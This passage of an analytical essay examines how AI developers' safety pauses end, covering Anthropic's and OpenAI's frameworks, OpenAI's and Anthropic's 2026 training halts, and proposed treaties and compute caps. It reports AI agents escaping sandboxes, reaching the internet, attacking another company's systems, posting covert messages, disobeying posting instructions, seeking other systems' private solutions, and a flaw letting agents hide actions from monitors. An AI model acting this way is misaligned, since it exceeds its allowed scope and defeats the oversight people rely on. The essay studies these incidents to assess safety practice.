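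If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay can also end without that argument, once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This sets a rough maximum length for the pause. If rivals keep advancing at their usual pace, the lead shrinks by one month for every month that Anthropic stays stopped, so

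$$\text{longest pause} \approx \text{current lead} - \text{smallest significant lead}$$

If Anthropic had an eight-month lead and the smallest significant lead were three months, its duty to pause would last about five months. In Gan's scenario, a lab that wanted to finish without stopping again needed 17.2 months. Anthropic doesn't define how large a lead must be to count as significant, and as the end of the pause approached, it would have a strong commercial reason to conclude that rivals had nearly caught up.

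This clause contains a form of hysteresis, but it concerns Anthropic's lead over rivals rather than danger. The duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence of its lead, but continues until Anthropic stops believing in that lead. Fairly good but unclear evidence wouldn't start a pause, but could keep one going. There is no similar gap for safety, because the strong argument that would end the delay would also have prevented it.

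The second situation arises when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay its work until it matches their overall reduction in risk. If rivals are close behind and even one of them lacks strong protections, neither situation applies and the policy does not require a delay.

The duty also does not cover models that cross only the biological weapons threshold. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, but the policy does not require a pause if those protections fall short.

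The duty could apply fairly soon. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It had not found any current model that exceeded the threshold. It also acknowledged that it had not always noticed significant acceleration immediately, so it might pass the threshold before realising the duty applied.

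The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The company must then publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These are useful checks on a decision to continue, but outside reviewers can only comment. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, without its consent.

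### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor seemed likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 added the exception for less careful rivals, and in version 3.0 rivals' conduct determines whether the company has a duty to delay.

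OpenAI's exception is narrower. The company can lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't have this protection. One of its examples of adequate security is a level that matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities. If the framework recommended level 4 security for a model but two rivals protected similar models at level 2, Google DeepMind could accept level 2 as well. If the rivals had the same clause, each company could cite the others' security and none would have to improve. A paused company could become eligible to restart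 because a rival had released a similar model with weak security.

Meta's exception is less direct. Under its framework, Meta stops development only if a model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta could argue that its own model was no longer unique. Other readings are possible, but a company under pressure to resume development would have reason to choose this one.

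All these clauses respond to a real problem, since a pause by one company may achieve little if another releases an equally dangerous model. A sensible exception would still require the company to show what the rival had done and explain how its own restart would affect total risk. OpenAI's conditions come closest to this, but they would be more convincing if an outside evaluator had to confirm that the company had met them.

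### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared twelve frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

One of the principles behind the criteria is close to a restart clause. A company should choose measurable indicators of risk and of how well its safeguards work, and link them so that reaching a certain level of risk requires a certain level of protection. If the company can't achieve that protection, it should commit to pausing development or deployment until it has sufficient controls. The thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

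Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0, so it reflects the older commitment to pause. The table gives the results by area, and its last column combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
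| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The rule about pausing until controls are sufficient falls under risk analysis and evaluation, where even the combined best practices score 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A company that hasn't defined acceptable risk can't show, when it wants to restart, that risk has returned to an acceptable level.

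Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and that it was unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warned could gradually weaken standards across the industry.

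The low scores don't prove that the companies are careless. They are based on written commitments, which can be better or worse than actual practice. The scoring also involved judgement, and it measured whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. AI companies have had far less time to develop their methods than airlines or nuclear operators, and some vagueness is reasonable when nobody knows which safeguards future models will need.

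Even so, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies could improve their frameworks considerably by copying one another, but they would have to write a stricter restart standard themselves.

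## How the AI training pauses of 2026 ended

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work on safety grounds more than once in 2026. Their frameworks barely covered restarting, so the companies mostly set the conditions for it case by case. Both preferred the term "pacing" for the general approach, and neither was stopping altogether, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out.

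The table lists the main pauses in rough order.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Staff use of that model | Not disclosed; limited access returned some weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | Models broke into another company's systems | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and some other tool use | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning |
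| OpenAI's Astra work | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability | Astra activities that fell short of new security requirements | From 7 August; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| OpenAI's largest run | Both of the events above | A very large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI's September halt | An agent reached the live internet during training | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Up to 11 days, ending on 1 October |
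| Anthropic's summer halt | Models reached real outside systems during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's next model | A decision to require a higher standard | Pre-training of one model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Three of OpenAI's pauses overlapped in August. Its products stayed on sale, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

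### Replaying past failures before restoring access

The earliest of these pauses concerned a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that arose when staff began using the model under monitoring. In one case, it published its results on a public website after staff had told it to post them only on the company's Slack. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted this behaviour, so the company paused internal use.

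During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and trained this one to remember them for longer. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can suspend it. Checking each action separately hadn't been enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

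Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. But one missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine, and it did no damage because it timed out. For a restart test, the potential harm of a missed action matters more than the actual harm, since the next such command might run.

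A replay is also limited as evidence because the model doesn't always repeat the same action, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the test covers only failures that staff already know about. OpenAI compensated by restoring access for limited use and continuing to monitor. It also set the safeguards conservatively at first, then tuned them to interrupt legitimate work less often. By 20 July, several weeks after access began to return, OpenAI had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards.

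Outsiders could not assess the restart when it happened because OpenAI described the pause only afterwards. A month later, Fortune wrote that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. That is true only if "development" excludes staff use of a finished model.

### Restarting in stages after the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack happened in July, while OpenAI was running internal cyber evaluations on several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a highly capable research model used only internally was mainly responsible. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

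OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed them to run code again with tighter limits and security, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them with attacks and extend the monitoring. OpenAI announced the halt on 18 August, after it had ended.

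On 7 August, OpenAI partially paused work on Astra. Each activity could restart once the team had moved it into an environment that met the new security requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. That order makes sense if the research helps to end the pause, although Alaga and Schuett had warned that safety work can also make models more capable.

The largest planned run had to wait for security work and for smaller training runs and tests. OpenAI wanted to use these to see how the model behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It published this plan on 18 August but did not say what results would be good enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place.

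A staged restart would normally move from the least dangerous work to the most dangerous. OpenAI's restart only partly followed this order. OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work before the large run, but on 1 September, four days after restarting that run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI's sequence could be reasonable, because a small run in a poorly isolated environment may be riskier than a large one in a well-isolated environment. It could also mean that OpenAI prepared the commercially important run first.

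The evidence that OpenAI published in early September mostly concerned Astra's release rather than the restarted run. In one test, staff gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks, along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if there were, say, 50 tests, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 7 percent. Astra may also have recognised some of the tests.

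OpenAI also tested its older safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack if they had been running during the evaluations. Part of the restart standard was therefore to give research models protection closer to what customers' models already had. OpenAI estimated that the ongoing monitoring requires about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If total computing power is fixed, that leaves about 17 percent less for the activity itself.

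### The September incident and its date

On 6 September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop work whenever it found that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and cited the summer pause as an example of keeping that commitment. It had to stop work again two weeks later.

An agent in a training run was supposed to search for information without access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's report gives the date as 20 September, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

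Some news reports give a different date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which reproduces an agency story, dates the incident to 2 September. This is probably a typing error for 20 September, because OpenAI later said the restart came on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI's monitors raised an alert about the problem within 15 minutes, and it reached human reviewers within another three, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report republished by a Beijing news site. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether they were supposed to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A rule OpenAI had announced in August gave staff 30 minutes to either show that a top-priority alert was false or pause the activity.

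OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It published the restart condition on 25 September, during the pause. Staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap, and they had to attack the system in further tests.

This was clearer than anything OpenAI had published during the summer pauses, but it left out the failed automatic stop, which had let a minor incident continue for hours. It also required OpenAI to carry out tests but set no standard for the results. A company could meet such a condition even if it found serious weaknesses and fixed only some of them.

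OpenAI found serious weaknesses when it set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, according to results quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They left their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI reported that it had not found an easy way for agents to do this while hiding from the monitors.

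After making repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. It also barred frontier training runs from accessing the internet. The agent in the September incident was already supposed to be offline, so better enforcement was the change that mattered for runs like that one.

The pause was probably shorter than 11 days for most of the work. OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else. If it decided this just before announcing it on 25 September, the wider pause lasted about six days.

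### Work that OpenAI did not resume

OpenAI never restarted the run that had caused the September halt. Instead, it planned a new run with more measures to keep the model to its task. The company could have argued that training would eventually stop the agent from getting around the restrictions, since the reward system had already penalised it for doing so.

Discarding the run was a stronger response than repairing the environment. A better barrier stops a model from reaching the internet, but the model may still have learned to look for ways around barriers. Someone deciding on a restart therefore needs to consider the model's training as well as its environment, and may have to discard expensive work.

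GPT-6.1 Astra was not released either. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A company has less need for a restart condition after shelving a release than after pausing training. It can keep selling its previous model and put its effort into the next one, whereas a training pause leaves it with a half-finished model and a strong reason to continue.

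The large run that restarted on 28 August was meant for future versions of Astra. If GPT-6.1 was one of them, OpenAI met its own security standard for restarting training and still produced a model it wasn't willing to release. The requirements for that restart mainly concerned the training environment, so meeting them was not evidence that the finished model would be safe.

### Anthropic's summer halt and its delay to pre-training

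When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Some of these measures were probably already under way when it spoke to Axios.

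Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models left the test environment and reached real systems. Qianlong reports that the isolation had been set up incorrectly in tests with an outside partner, and that two of the affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

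The incidents do not directly contradict Anthropic's claim about its guardrails, because they occurred in a partner's tests. But they had gone unnoticed until the review, so the company had weak grounds for saying in August that it did not need to pause.

Anthropic's second pause was different because no incident caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of 30 November. The company had decided that its next generation of models would need better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, for example, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

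During the pause, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from work on making models more capable to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated clusters. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay.

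Anthropic will extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). This is better than a fixed end date because six weeks is a minimum and the company has to decide to resume. However, Anthropic has not defined what would satisfy it. The delay was still in force in early December.

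Anthropic also introduced a recurring pause. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. The pause ends automatically, so its value depends on what staff learn about the model in those two weeks. Amodei recommends a pause of 60 to 90 days.

Some models were delayed even after training. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June and later suspended the general release of some newer models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Other products, including two new models on 9 November, came out on schedule while pre-training was paused.

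In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Higher standards without a margin

The table compares how OpenAI ended its pauses with how Anthropic plans to end its delay.

| Pause | Restart condition public beforehand? | Higher standard than before? | Staged restart? | Who decided that the fixes were adequate? |
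|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | No | Yes, with new tests and monitoring of whole sessions | Yes, limited access first | OpenAI |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | No | Yes, for isolation and monitoring | Yes, one workload at a time | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's Astra work | Yes, the new security requirements | Yes | Yes, safety research first | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest run | In outline, with no pass mark | Yes, for security and evidence of alignment | It followed smaller runs | OpenAI |
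| OpenAI's September halt | Yes, closing the gap and further testing | Yes, with internet access barred | Training and internal use resumed on the same day | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next model | Only "satisfied" with progress | Yes | Not yet known | Anthropic |

OpenAI became more open about its conditions over the summer. It disclosed the first two pauses after they had ended, but by September it was publishing a condition while work was still stopped. None of the conditions included a number that an outsider could check.

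In every row, the company required more of the work after the pause than before. OpenAI applied its new rules to comparable work whether or not that work had stopped, so they aren't hysteresis, the stricter restart threshold that the written frameworks lack. For example, it now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

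Raising the standard for everyone makes the resumed work safer, but it leaves no margin above the new minimum, so a slightly stronger model or a small measurement error could force another pause.

### Whether OpenAI was oscillating

The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. That looks like the feedback cycle described earlier, in which a pause lowers the danger without removing its cause. In both incidents, agents reached the internet from an environment meant to prevent it.

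OpenAI's statements give this reading some support. In August, it wrote that it had designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not by itself give a model unauthorised internet access. In September, a single gap gave a model such access. OpenAI had said those controls applied to higher-risk and untrusted workloads, so the September run may not have had all of them. If so, the company started or restarted that run before finishing the protection.

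The other explanation is that OpenAI had become better at noticing problems. Before August, its monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools, so it might have missed the same event in June. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how it had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. In September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. OpenAI also rated the September incident less severe than the earlier ones, yet it paused a wider range of work.

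Better detection can make a company look worse while it is improving. If agents break out of their environments eight times a month and monitors catch two, the company sees two incidents. If breakouts fall to four a month and monitors catch all of them, the company sees four.

I think detection explains why the second halt came so soon, but it doesn't show that the August restart was sound. OpenAI had already attacked its research environments in tests during the two-week pause. When it tried again in September, its agents found several more ways out. Some of those weaknesses may have been new, but others were probably there on 28 August, when the large run restarted, so the first round of testing had given too much reassurance.

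Later incidents should help distinguish the two explanations. If OpenAI's monitoring is improving and its repairs last, any further halts should follow smaller incidents that staff stop sooner. If incidents of the same size keep appearing a few weeks after each restart, the pauses aren't fixing the cause. A mixed pattern is also possible, because stronger models may find weaknesses that earlier ones couldn't. OpenAI has said it may need more temporary pauses as its models improve.

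### Outside checks on the repairs

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. For those three weeks, the public could not question whether the company had met its published condition.

The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

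This is a serious omission because OpenAI's safety case for the September run had relied on monitoring to catch any agent that reached the internet. If agents could hide from the monitors, that part of the case failed. When the review became public, only OpenAI, which wanted to resume training, had confirmed the fixes. They may well work, and OpenAI had good reason to make them properly.

In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information that METR and Redwood received for their audit of the Hugging Face attack. An outside review is little use as a restart check if the company can leave out the systems it has just repaired.

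Anthropic's delay is hard to verify for a different reason. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pre-training or will see the day it begins. The delay can be partly checked against Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October, in which the company had already said that it had chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even the sceptical blogger believes that Anthropic postponed something. The filing doesn't show whether the company's security will be good enough in January.

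METR could check that, because it has had staff inside Anthropic since October. It would need to know the standard in advance and be free to say publicly whether Anthropic had met it.

Outside testers could also help to estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose a company's own team finds 10 weaknesses, an independent team finds 8, and 4 of them are the same. If every weakness is equally easy to find and the teams search independently, the estimated total is

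$$\frac{10 \times 8}{4} = 20$$

Together the teams have found 14 weaknesses, so about 6 remain. If only one weakness had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 80, with 63 still to find. Some weaknesses are harder to find than others, and two teams often miss the same hard ones, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. A company whose outside testers keep finding weaknesses that its own team missed should delay the restart and keep searching.

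## Restart conditions in proposed agreements and in law

Each company that paused in 2026 decided for itself when to resume. An agreement or a law could give that decision to someone else and make rivals stop at the same time. Drafters of such schemes have focused much more on getting everyone to stop than on how the halt would end.

### Six proposals compared

The two newest proposals come from OpenAI. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on common limits and keep to them until monitoring improves. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of such limits in *People must remain in control of the future*.

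Three other proposals depend on governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would cut off the computing power for very large training runs. A third scheme, modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, would keep AI a minimum "breakout time" away from dangerous capabilities. The sixth proposal in the table, the Statement on Superintelligence, includes no means of enforcing its ban.

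| Proposal | What ends or loosens the halt | Who certifies it | What guards against a relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Nobody named | Further limits later |
| OpenAI (Altman and Brockman) | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability | Nobody named | A new test at each threshold |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | A coalition of states | Compute limits, chip tracking and research bans |
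| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Regulators raise the compute ceiling | Regulators, with an expert panel | Controls in the chips and the supply chain |
| Breakout time | Danger is far enough away at a higher level | An authority overseeing the pause | The ceiling can fall again |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

### A ceiling held until monitoring improves

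Pachocki proposes that developers agree in advance on a capability level that none of them will cross, measured partly by perplexity, and on what they must achieve before going further. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to keep getting less reliable. Agreeing on these requirements early would avoid the circularity in OpenAI's own Critical clause.

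Pachocki has so far specified neither part. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 in his essay is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants (Exame, 2026).

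A milestone that only names an invention has the same weakness as a safeguards standard that only lists measures. Requiring a level of performance would be safer, such as catching at least 95 percent of the misbehaviour that testers plant. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a developer would have to catch 59 planted cases out of 59. Even then, passing the test would permit models above the ceiling, although the test would have covered only models at or below it.

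Altman and Brockman's version addresses part of this problem by restarting the whole industry in stages. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards again at each threshold, so passing one test would permit only one further step. If monitoring stopped working at the third step, developers would have to wait there, and the damage would depend on how large the steps are.

Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far AI exceeds human abilities, and would let that limit rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. They don't specify whether people using AI tools count as more capable. If so, each new model could help raise the limit for the next one.

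A single perplexity limit would also stop some companies sooner than others. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose the limit is 0.70 per token. A company using 1.3 tokens per word would reach it at 0.91 per word, and one using 1.6 would reach it at 1.12, so the second would have to stop with a weaker model. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, but developers would need to agree on the adjustment before anyone got close to the limit.

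Zach Stein-Perlman raised the most serious objection in a comment on the same post. He argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, a test applied honestly would keep the ceiling in place for years. Companies could still sell their products and train models below the ceiling, so a long wait would hurt them less than a complete stop. Davidmanheim would begin by halting all training until developers had agreed on the rules.

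Nothing yet binds companies to either version. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman said discussing perplexity could help companies keep their promise, made in the voluntary White House Accord, to establish safety standards.

### Bans and compute limits

The Statement on Superintelligence requires both consensus and public support before its ban ends, which is the most demanding end condition and the most open to interpretation. A government that measured public support with polls would face the same noise as a developer measuring an incident rate. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so if support hovered around a 60 percent threshold, the ban could lift one month and return the next. Lifting it above 65 percent and reimposing it below 55 would prevent most of these reversals. But reimposing a ban may do no good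 once someone has built a superintelligence, so the evidence has to be strong before the ban first lifts.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's later draft treaty is more detailed. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and stop research that brings superintelligence closer, until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Inspectors would still need a test for whether the coalition has reached that goal.

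MIRI's researchers treat their numerical limits as best guesses and suggest that such details might belong outside the agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, each country negotiates its inspections in a separate agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States could also put the restart test in a separate document. They could then update it as the science improved, but could also weaken it with less public attention.

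Voting rules can make the restart test harder to weaken. A neutral board of experts could lower a compute limit by a quick vote, while exceeding the limit would require a supermajority of the board and the agreement of every member state. This builds hysteresis into the procedure by making the limit harder to loosen than to tighten. However, requiring unanimity may block justified restarts. If ten states decided independently and each had a 90 percent chance of approving a justified restart, all ten would approve it only about 35 percent of the time.

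Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely more on physical control. Regulators would track advanced chips from the factory to the user, restrict their export and production, and require hardware that refuses to run training above a set amount of computation. One mechanism is a licence that the chips need to operate. With such licences, a halt would continue until somebody issued new ones, even if officials did nothing, whereas a halt by legal order weakens when officials stop enforcing it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready.

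They also want an expert panel to revise the compute ceiling regularly, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less computation. If efficiency doubled every nine months, a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after a year to hold capability constant. These revisions would maintain the pause as algorithms improved, but regulators would need separate evidence that larger training runs had become safe before raising the ceiling.

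### Breakout time and the Iran deal

The nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. Applied to AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones. "Dangerous" here means fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons. The permitted level has to leave enough time for other countries to notice a violation and stop it:

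$$\text{breakout time} > \text{time to detect} + \text{time to respond}$$

The scheme's target is two to three years. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that what looks like three years might really be one, which is roughly the least that governments would need.

Unlike uranium, AI helps to develop more capable AI, so progress speeds up as it nears a dangerous level. A capability ceiling that looks well below that level could therefore leave very little warning. Breakout time also depends on the number of chips, so it can be the same for a strong model with few chips as for a weaker model with many.

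Suppose the permitted level is 80 on a scale where 100 is dangerous, and a violator could advance 10 points a year, so the breakout time is two years. If someone publishes a method that speeds progress up by a quarter, the breakout time falls to about 19 months. To restore the two years, the overseeing authority would have to lower the permitted level to 75, which could mean ordering companies to delete their best models. The halt might even begin with deletions, since in September 2026 the scheme's proponent thought full self-improvement was only one or two years away.

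The ceiling can also rise. If inspectors learned to detect violations in one month instead of six, the required breakout time would fall by five months and developers could build somewhat stronger models, but those models would be no safer. A breakout rule can keep developers some distance from dangerous capabilities, but it has no test for when they may develop those capabilities, so an agreement would need a separate safety standard for that.

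Under the Iran deal, other countries lifted their main nuclear sanctions in January 2016, only after an outside inspector, the IAEA, had verified that Iran had taken the agreed steps. But the main enrichment limits that kept Iran from expanding its nuclear programme were due to expire on fixed dates, mostly 10 to 15 years after the deal, whether or not anyone trusted Iran more by then. Critics of the deal concentrated on these dates.

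The deal also had a "snapback" provision for relapses. If a member complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto of that vote would let the sanctions return, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. After a restart, an AI agreement could likewise reimpose the halt automatically following a credible warning, unless the members agreed that work could continue.

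The snapback mechanism worked as designed but did not save the deal. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then far exceeded the deal's limits. Sanctions returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback, though Iran, Russia and China disputed the legality of that step.

### When one restart frees the others

OpenAI has complained that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and gave its September pause as an example. A shared halt would remove that uncertainty only until the laboratories restarted.

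Some company clauses make the problem worse because a safer company's restart could release a less safe one from its duty to delay. Anthropic's remaining duty to delay ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a careful rival meets a high standard and resumes, that lead shrinks, and Anthropic may then resume without meeting the same standard.

A halt that ends for everyone when one member leaves is also fragile. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of restarting too early. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. An agreement should therefore make each permission to restart apply to only one company. If a company cheats, the agreement could let the others match its capability but not exceed it, and penalize only the cheater.

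The order in which developers restart also matters, because some would gain a lot from going first. Suppose company A meets the standard four months into a halt, B after six months and C after ten. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | When A, B and C resume | A's head start over C | Development lost by companies already meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each resumes when ready | Months 4, 6 and 10 | 6 months | None |
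| All wait for the last | Month 10 for all | None | 10 months |
| Restart dates every three months | Months 6, 6 and 12 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Each resumes when ready, at half speed until all are ready | Months 4, 6 and 10 | 3 months | 5 months |

If each company resumes when it is ready, good safety work earns a large reward, but auditors face strong pressure to pass a company that is falling behind. Waiting until the last company is ready removes the head start and gives the first company a reason to share its safety methods with the last. But it also lets the last company hold up everyone else, and the first gains nothing by finishing early. Fixed restart dates help little with either problem, though they give auditors time to compare applications.

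The half-speed rule seems the best of the four. It halves C's loss, still rewards A, and lets inspectors watch the resumed work while it is going slowly. It would need a time limit, or C could keep its rivals at half speed indefinitely by never meeting the standard.

Another remedy is to avoid a complete stop. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* describes a scheme in which all laboratories would lengthen the minimum time between their frontier releases together, so none would lose much ground to another. If an outsider defected, they could shorten the intervals again without restarting frozen projects. But the scheme defines a frontier release as a model's first public deployment, so a laboratory could keep training stronger models for internal use and then release one far ahead of its last.

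### The surge when a halt ends

Companies can keep buying chips and improving algorithms during a halt. If chips double every c months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every a months, then after a halt of T months the computing power effectively available for training has grown by

$$\text{growth} = 2^{T/c\,+\,T/a}$$

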